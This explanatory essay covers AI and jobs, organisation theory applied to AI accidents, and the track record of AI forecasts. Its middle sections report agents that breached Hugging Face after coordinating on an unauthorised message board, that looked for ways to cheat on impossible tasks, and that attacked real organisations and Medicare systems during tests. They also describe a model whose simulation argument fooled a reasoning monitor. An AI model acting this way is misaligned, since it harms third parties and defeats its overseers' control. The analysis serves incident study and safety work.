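If the curve is steep, the employment gap for young workers should widen faster and faster. It reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025 and grew by another four points in the next eleven months, so its growth slowed slightly even though AI models improved a great deal. This counts a little against the steep curve. But a single lasting cut in hiring would also produce a gap that grows and then levels off, because people spend only four years in the 22–25 age group. By the end of November 2026, everyone who was in the group when ChatGPT came out will have left it. If the gap keeps growing well into 2027, employers must be cutting junior hiring further,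 rather than just keeping it at its new lower level. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) is part of a monthly series that tracks the gap.

Amodei also expects companies to replace their existing staff. But in the payroll data, the rate at which people leave exposed jobs has fallen since 2022 for both young and experienced workers. If that rate began to rise among experienced staff, mainly at firms that had adopted AI, the rise would be hard to explain by remote work or the pandemic. Humlum and Vestergaard's method could detect such a change once Danish records cover the years when firms began using agents.

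## What does the study of organisations add to the study of AI accidents?

A firm's habits and chain of command affect how much it gains from AI. They also affect what happens when an AI system does something dangerous, even at a company full of AI specialists.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI intended the AI agents to work alone and offline, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using such a board about six weeks before the breach.

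AI specialists are the right people to explain why the agents behaved this way, but sociologists, political scientists and safety engineers have spent more than forty years studying questions like why nobody stopped the tests.

### Accidents without a large mistake

The sociologist Charles Perrow started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps that supplied cooling water stopped, and the backup pumps couldn't help because maintenance staff had left their valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had shut. The reactor was running dry, but the operators thought it had too much water and cut the emergency supply.

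None of these faults was large. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Interaction is complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see at the time. Coupling is tight when one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a problem spreads before anyone can understand it. He placed whole industries on a chart with these two dimensions:

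| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly predictable interactions | Assembly lines, post offices | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities, mines, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |

Perrow thought research firms were complex but loosely coupled, because experiments can go wrong in surprising ways, though staff can usually stop them and try again later. OpenAI's testing operation was complex, because tests that its engineers thought were separate turned out to be connected.

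Its coupling is harder to judge. The agents worked day and night, faster than people could read what they were doing. But a reactor stays dangerously hot after its operators shut it down, whereas a company can pause a test at any time and lose only time and money. The coupling at OpenAI was tight mainly because of the company's schedule and its rules about stopping a test, which managers can change. People also had weeks to prevent the breach, so it probably wasn't a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

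### Organisations that rarely fail

Perrow thought that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs two incompatible kinds of control. Its operators need freedom to deal with surprises because the system is complex, but they also need strict central orders because tight coupling leaves no time to improvise. He recommended abandoning nuclear power.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that some organisations meet both demands. They studied air-traffic control, electricity supply and American aircraft carriers, and called these high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes how a carrier's crew follows the ordinary naval hierarchy most of the time, but during flight operations even junior sailors can halt a landing. Researchers in this tradition tell of a seaman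 on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on deck. His superiors diverted aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and then commended him.

An AI laboratory could copy these habits, but a carrier's crew practises the same operations thousands of times with aircraft that change slowly, while a laboratory has to test a new model every few months. The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good safety records, so their work doesn't show how many other organisations had the same habits and failed anyway.

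The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a favourable case for high-reliability theory, because the military had plenty of money, disciplined staff and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. But Sagan found a long list of near misses in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an airbase in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and raised a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead, and pilots prepared to take off in jets carrying nuclear weapons until someone drove onto the runway to stop them.

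Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better. Defenders of high-reliability theory can answer that somebody did stop the jets, so the organisation's backups worked. Near misses alone can't settle the argument. Sagan's evidence about learning is stronger, because he found that military organisations often hid close calls or blamed individuals instead of fixing the cause.

### When the engineers were right

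The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in his appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it near 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose one.

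NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the risk was 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, the chance was less than one in a million. The true risk changed as NASA modified the shuttle, but not by nearly enough to make the managers' figure plausible.

Here the people who knew the machine judged the danger far better than the people who ran the organisation. But Feynman didn't find that all engineers were right. Engineers at the company that built the main engines put the risk of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300. A safety officer made a more reliable estimate by counting past failures. Of almost 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought special care might bring the risk to a little below 1 in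 100.

Managers had been reasoning differently about the booster rockets' rubber joint seals, whose failure destroyed Challenger. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to burn at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, that doesn't show it is three times as strong as necessary.

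The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals. Each time a seal came back burned, engineers and managers studied it, found reasons to consider the risk acceptable and approved the next flight. After several rounds, they regarded damage that the design had not allowed for as normal. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It did not require anyone to break a rule, and the engineers who later objected had taken part in it.

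Those engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months before the launch that a seal failure could kill a crew. The night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, the engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

The engineers had not presented their best evidence. They discussed damaged seals from both warm and cold flights, which made temperature look unimportant. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had seal damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The engineers also had to prove at the meeting that the launch was unsafe, although a contractor normally had to show that it was safe. The senior NASA officials who gave the final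 approval never heard about the objection. Vaughan calls this last problem structural secrecy, meaning that the division of work keeps information from decision-makers even when nobody is trying to hide it.

The people whose judgement deserved trust had examined the damaged seals or counted rocket failures, and they were judging a particular machine in particular conditions. The engineers were right about the seals, but that did not make them good at persuading an organisation.

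### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced it to the agents' message board, and Axios reports that the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage. A security team closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed within days, the agents set up another board, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

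According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand what the messages between agents meant. Another team had seen one of the agents using the board in May. This is close to Vaughan's structural secrecy. There is less evidence that OpenAI had normalised deviance. That would require staff to have examined the behaviour repeatedly and accepted it, and the evidence here is a single decision by on-call staff.

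The comparison with Feynman's engineers fails in one respect. Thiokol's engineers asked for a delay and their managers refused, whereas the OpenAI staff on call decided themselves that the test could continue. Neither OpenAI's summary nor Axios mentions anyone in the May team asking to stop the test. A rule that managers must always listen to the engineers nearest the system might therefore have made no difference.

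OpenAI had tools that could have helped. It was already using automated monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It had also left out the protections its public products have, because the tests were meant to show what the models could do without them. Operators at Chernobyl had likewise switched off some of the reactor's protections for the safety test during which it exploded in 1986. Perrow had warned that safety measures can themselves cause accidents, and a test of dangerous abilities is a likely example of such a measure.

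Some of the test questions were also broken. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Somebody could have checked beforehand whether each unsolved task had a solution, although a laboratory also wants some tasks that no model has solved yet.

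OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the opposite of what happened on the night before Challenger's launch. The rule will only work if false alarms are fairly rare, because staff who have paused for many of them may be quick to dismiss a real one.

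### Three laboratories and one contractor

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises built by a contractor, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had known about the error.

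Models from Meta and OpenAI also attacked outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The Hugging Face breach didn't involve Irregular, as ComplexDiscovery points out.

Confusion between an exercise and reality is an old problem. Sagan describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a real satellite came into view. In one of Irregular's exercises, a fictional company turned out to share its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to a human oversight. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. It now plans to agree each test's setup more clearly with its customers.

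The harmful runs were easy to miss because they were rare. Anthropic first found six among 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If runs went wrong independently at that rate, a batch of 1,000 would have a 4% chance of containing a harmful one, but the whole set would almost certainly contain at least one. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had only a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. The office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic has also disclosed a harmful run from January that its first search missed and that it didn't find until August.

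Backups often add less safety than expected, as Sagan explained in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). People may check less when they think someone else will do it, and a single fault can defeat several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Using both a laboratory and a contractor may therefore not provide two independent chances to catch an error. The three laboratories compete with one another, but they shared the contractor's mistakes because they all relied on it. It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular assumed that the other company had checked the connection, but a written agreement on who had to check would have removed the doubt.

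Leaders who make safety a priority can still overlook dangers. Anthropic had already done much of what the high-reliability researchers recommend. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to improve security and moved about 150 product engineers from their usual work to help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies, and that Anthropic's reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

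Outside experts were less forgiving of the contractor. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline during such tests was a basic control measure. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward noted that Irregular had explained the shared name in three incompatible ways: as a failed check, something it could hardly have known, and a website that might have appeared after the test was written. Each would need a different remedy. He also complained that Irregular gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the improvements.

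An organisational explanation can also be too convenient when the model is at fault too. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It withdrew that judgement after a longer analysis, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. One model had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet but kept finding reasons to think otherwise. Closing the connection would have prevented all the incidents, but the contractor's mistake doesn't explain why a model carried on, and AI specialists were needed to find that out.

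### Three months before the prime minister's office knew

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament that allow a rough breakdown of the delay that followed.

| Stage | Time taken |
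|---|---|
| From the agent's access on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the national cyber-security officials learning of it | 9 days |

Advances in AI research could shorten only the first stage, by helping the company notice sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI then emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called this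 way of notifying the government unacceptable.

Slow reporting is common in organisations outside AI. The Medicare agency told the privacy regulator about 165 data breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, and iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* says that it reported 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of the breach. Those cases aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI's agent was the intruder and the agency didn't know that anyone had been inside its system. OpenAI had also been quick to admit its role in the Hugging Face attack, doing so publicly one day after making the connection, though Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

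The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information. Early disclosures can contain errors. Within days of finding the July incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, but it later had to correct the account it published that same week. A victim who can close a security hole a month earlier will probably think early notice is worth a later correction.

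### Engineers who include the organisation

Some engineers have long treated managers and regulators as part of the system they design. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist and professor of aeronautics at MIT, sets out this approach, called system safety, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system. The legs and software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander both worked as designed, but investigators think it crashed in 1999 because the software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines.

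Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, from the regulator and the company's managers down to the machine. For each instruction, the analyst asks what would happen if it never came, came at the wrong time, was wrong or ended too soon. The analyst also asks what each person in the diagram believes about the parts below them and how they would find out if that belief were wrong.

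At OpenAI, nobody gave the instruction to stop the test in June, and the instruction to restart it came in July before anyone in charge understood the message board. At Anthropic, the problem was a false belief that the contractor's tests were offline. In the spring, an analyst could have asked about all three problems without any idea of how an agent would misbehave. But such an analysis produces a long list of possible failures, and nobody would have known then which three to fix first.

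In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe bring this tradition to AI. They examine failures of deployed systems and find that AI researchers' technical vocabulary describes only part of what went wrong. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI.

A similar criticism comes from research on fairness. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues describe five "abstraction traps" for engineers who simplify a social problem so that they can solve it technically. An engineer in the framing trap might test whether a program predicts reoffending fairly but ignore how judges use its scores. The portability trap is to reuse a solution in a setting it doesn't suit, and the formalism trap is to suppose that a mathematical definition captures everything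 people mean by a word such as fairness. Engineers can also overlook how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it (the ripple effect trap) or assume that the best solution must be technical (the solutionism trap).

A laboratory falls into the framing trap if it tests its models and its isolated computers but not whether a warning at night reaches someone who can act on it. The response to the incidents risks solutionism, because much of it consists of more automated monitoring. Anthropic tried its new monitors on the records of its three main incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, but one that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying case because it accepted the model's argument that the model was in a simulation.

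### Foresight and hindsight

AI specialists had broadly foreseen the agents' cheating. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, warned of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that switches off its vision so that it can't see any mess. Anthropic had also reported milder versions of its models' recklessness before the incidents.

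But the events still surprised researchers who study such behaviour. One of the investigators behind METR's report wrote a post titled "The Hugging Face attack surprised me" for the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning either. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Organisation theorists would have expected somebody at OpenAI to have seen a warning that never reached the people in charge, and trouble at the boundary between companies' responsibilities. In *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018), the governance scholar Matthijs Maas had already applied Perrow's theory to AI. But predictions like these include no date or probability, and they would fit almost any large organisation, including the many that never have a serious accident.

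Hindsight makes both groups look better. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know the outcome of a historical event overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone reading about OpenAI now will pick out the alarm of 27 June. To judge the staff who let the test continue, we would need to know how many similar alarms had been followed by no harm. If there had been 200 that spring, ignoring them was harmless 199 times, though it may still have been a bad policy if each pause would have taken only an hour. The term "reward hacking" covers both a robot that shuts its eyes and an attack by 700 agents, so almost any cheating for a score would count as a correct prediction.

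OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the monitors work, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had never seen.

Most of the evidence about AI companies as organisations comes from the companies themselves. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied what the agents did, but their remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident or what it planned to change. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, and The Decoder reports that these would examine whether a developer's planned remedies would work. Anthropic has agreed to let METR question its employees, who may share confidential information,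 for at least eight weeks. Vaughan had records of the decisions that came before the disaster, so she could show that NASA had come to accept the burned seals as normal. The equivalent at an AI company would be records of the alerts that staff examined and dismissed in the months when nothing seemed wrong.

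## Whose forecasts about AI and its effects have come true?

Hindsight distorts our judgement of a forecast less when the forecaster recorded a claim and a date before the event. AI specialists and economists have both made forecasts like this for about seventy years. Each forecast needs one score for its accuracy about AI's capabilities and another for its accuracy about AI's effects.

### A founder of AI who trusted the labour market

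Critics of AI forecasts usually start with Herbert Simon, who helped found the field in the 1950s. He was also an economist and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In 1957 he gave a speech written with his colleague Allen Newell. They claimed that machines could already think, learn and create, and would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, remarks on how much they expected within about ten years. They predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but this took forty.

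Simon wrote in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. AGIRecord, a website that collects AI predictions, marks this one as incorrect, which is hard to dispute, because no machine in 1985 could clean a hotel room.

But Simon didn't expect mass unemployment. He called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative, according to a contributor to The New York Review of Books. One of his reasons was comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can type 100 letters or repair 10 engines in a day, and a person can type 10 letters or repair 5 engines. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to repair one engine, it could type ten letters, while the person could type only two. As long as machines are scarce, the firm does best to have the machine type and the person repair.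 The argument implies that the person will have useful work, but not that the work will pay well if machines become very cheap.

Digitopoly (2019) cites a theoretical result from Simon's book that new technology won't lower every worker's wages, and should raise the average wage if capital gets cheaper relative to consumer goods. In a 1960 essay about the company of 1985, Simon predicted that people would keep their advantage over machines in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in getting around on rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI.

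The economist Robert Heilbroner disagreed with Herbert Simon about jobs. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) describes his warning that human labour was gradually becoming redundant. Modern Age lists Heilbroner among the signers of *The Triple Revolution*, a 1964 memorandum about automation and unemployment, along with Gunnar Myrdal, who, like Simon, later won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon replied to Heilbroner in The New York Review of Books in 1966 that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs. American unemployment was below 4% at the time, after half a century of rapid technical change. The number of jobs in the United States has more than doubled since.

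Simon's forecast of economic growth was less accurate. In the same letter he expected average income to reach $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. If he meant inflation-adjusted dollars, he was predicting growth of 3.5% a year, but American output per person has grown at only about 2%.

Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of automatic control, made the opposite mistake about jobs. He warned around 1950 that automatic machines would cause unemployment that made the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke" (The American Interest, 2020). American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and has never come close to that since, even in the pandemic. So the best forecast of employment in this early debate came from an AI specialist, though he used an economist's argument.

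### Ten years without a shortage of work for radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or at most ten, a period that is now almost over.

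Hinton was wrong about AI's effects. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in those ten years. In May 2026, 7,469 radiology posts were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was over 48% higher than in 2015. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

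His forecast about AI's capability is harder to judge. A year after he spoke, the model CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. But most of these models detect one finding in one type of image, and Mousa reports that their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. A radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

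General-purpose models can attempt to read any image. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested several on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* later reported 51% for the newer model, a lead of only three cases over the trainees. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that many models gave wrong findings with full confidence in a second version of the test. The researchers chose hard cases, so the scores don't show how models would do on routine scans. Hinton was right about many narrow tasks but seems to have been too early about reading images in general.

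Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in Toronto, also separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnosing from his advice to stop training radiologists. He thinks Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but that the advice depended on much outside that expertise. Gans found the argument compelling when he heard it. He and his co-authors then studied what radiologists do, and their book listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, such as choosing the image and overriding the machine. Gans is pleased with that forecast, but it was cautious, since it covered only "the short and medium term" and left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill the roles.

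The usual explanation for Hinton's mistake is that reading images is a small part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which reading images took 36% of radiologists' time. But Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged the same study with one of a neuroradiology trainee and put performing and interpreting scans at about 67%, a broader category that also includes procedures and writing reports. AI can help draft reports, so it could affect more of the job than the 36% suggests. Other causes must therefore have mattered too. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Doctors also order more scans as scans get faster.

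Even wide adoption doesn't guarantee the expected benefit. In the 1990s, trials found that radiologists who used early detection software read mammograms more accurately. The American government began paying for it in 2001, and by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from community clinics found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

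In a new forecast, Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford who also works on AI, expects AI to cut the hours radiologists need by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. He thinks growing demand for scans will make job losses unlikely. By his central estimate, the number of scans would have to grow by 49% to keep total hours the same (1 / 0.67 ≈ 1.49). He notes that cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled over the past decade, which is growth of about 41% every five years. If all scans grew that fast, radiologists' total hours would still fall by about 5%. The current shortage of radiologists could absorb that fall, and he says his estimates are probably at the high end. But the margin is small, and Hinton's forecast could look less wrong in 2031 than it does now.

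### Seventy occupations, labelled by hand

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the risk of automation for 702 occupations. Frey studies the economics of technology and Osborne is a machine-learning researcher, so the paper combined the two kinds of expertise that the question seems to need.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne held a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving a 1 to those a computer could take over and a 0 to the rest. In a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel (2017), they called these labels subjective and said they were based on "eyeballing" lists of each job's tasks. They then trained a statistical model to find what the occupations labelled 1 had in common, using ratings of how much dexterity, originality and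 social skill each job takes. When they applied the model to all 702 occupations, it put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation over the next decade or two.

The model could only extend the workshop's opinions to more occupations. If the researchers had misjudged the 70 occupations they assessed, the probabilities for all 702 would be wrong in the same way, even if the statistical method worked well.

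A group at the University of Mannheim estimated that only 9% of jobs were at risk, which was lower than Frey and Osborne's estimate. Frey and Osborne later discussed the difference in *Automation and the future of work*. The Mannheim researchers looked at what individual workers did instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. For example, if two-thirds of bookkeepers also spend much of their week with clients, Frey and Osborne's method might count every bookkeeper as at risk, while the Mannheim method might count only a third of them.

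Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends in about 2033. Their 47% was an estimate of the jobs computers could take over, not of how many would disappear, so the more than 20 million jobs that American employers had added by 2025 don't refute it. Many readers took it as a forecast of unemployment, though.

Some of the probabilities already look wrong as forecasts of what computers can do. Frey and Osborne gave both writers and developers of application software about a 4% chance of automation, because they expected creative work to be especially hard for computers. Ten years later, language models were drafting essays and programs, though neither occupation has disappeared. The machine-learning researchers at the workshop did not foresee which kinds of work computers would be able to do first, even though they were judging their own subject.

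### Amodei on code and unemployment

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. This didn't happen for software in general. METR (2026) put the share of changes on GitHub that came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at about 4% in February 2026. That figure leaves out other companies' tools and code that people copied from a chatbot, so AI's full share was higher, but it was very unlikely to be near 90%. The claim would be easier to defend if Amodei had limited it to AI companies, where programmers use these tools far more than most.

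Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment runs until May 2030. Employment data show no such rise so far, but nobody can fairly mark the forecast as wrong before then. His forecast about code gives a reason to expect the one about jobs to be premature too. He knows more about AI and programming than about labour markets, yet the change he expected in coding within months was still far off almost a year later.

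### What economists missed

Economists have made equally large mistakes about work. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a hundred years living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people would work fifteen hours a week. He was right about living standards, but full-time workers still work around forty hours a week, so predicting output correctly was not enough to predict working time.

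More recently, many economists misjudged the effects of trade with China. In the 1990s they expected Americans who lost factory jobs to imports to move to other work fairly quickly. But David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Shock* (2016) that wages and employment stayed low for at least a decade in the places most exposed to Chinese imports. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in the same year that these imports had eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. Paul Krugman, who won a Nobel prize for his work on trade, acknowledged in 2019 that he and other economists had given too little attention to particular communities.

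This is a serious mark against economists, because they are supposed to be experts on how workers adjust to a shock. It wasn't a dated forecast like Simon's, and economists discovered the error themselves. But their reassurance that workers displaced by AI will find other jobs depends on the same kind of adjustment.

Economists also have a poor record of predicting recessions, which any forecast of unemployment has to allow for. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund found that in the 1990s private forecasters predicted only two of 60 recessions a year ahead.

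Economists who predicted the limits of computers have tended to set them too low. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The New Division of Labor* (2004) that a computer could hardly replace a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had been driving themselves on public roads. In 2015 Autor wrote in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that the challenges of replacing people in tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense "remain immense". He gave no date, so the statement can't be strictly false, but few people reading it in 2015 would have expected the progress language models have since made on such tasks. Acemoglu made a milder form of the same error, and has admitted that models improved faster than he expected.

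### One experiment, two professions, the same wrong answer

All these forecasters answered different questions, which makes it hard to compare them. METR put a single question to both professions in 2025.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who contributed to large public software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, that took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The researchers paid them $150 an hour, and the programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. When they used AI, it was mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming at the time.

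Before the results were known, 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts read a description of the study and predicted how AI would change the time each task took. They could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate prediction.

| Who made the estimate | Estimated change in time per task | Distance from the measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | 39% less | 58 points |
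| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 57 points |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less | 43 points |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less | 39 points |
| Measured result | 19% more | |

Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, yet as a group their forecasts were no more accurate than the economists'. They would have known from their knowledge of the models how well Claude could write code, but they also needed to know how much it would help someone already familiar with a project that had over a million lines of code, strict standards and many unwritten rules. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it wrote. They knew the projects, and their forecast was the least wrong, but they still expected AI to save them time, when it actually slowed them down. Even after finishing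 the work, they believed it had saved them time.

This is only one result, though, from 16 people, and the plausible effects ranged from 2% to 39% more time. The 88 experts all missed the same number, so their errors count as one failed forecast rather than 88. Becker and colleagues also warn that AI may well help on smaller or less familiar projects.

The speed-up the experts predicted may have come later than they expected. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect.

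METR considers these results unreliable. It had cut the pay to $50 an hour, and many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The missing tasks are probably those on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger than it measured. A forecast of 38% may have been badly wrong for early 2025 but closer to the truth a year later.

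People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Workers may use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as making needlessly elaborate charts. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. Their work may be different, but they also knew that programmers in the first trial had overestimated how much AI sped them up.

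### Right about AI and wrong about hydrogen

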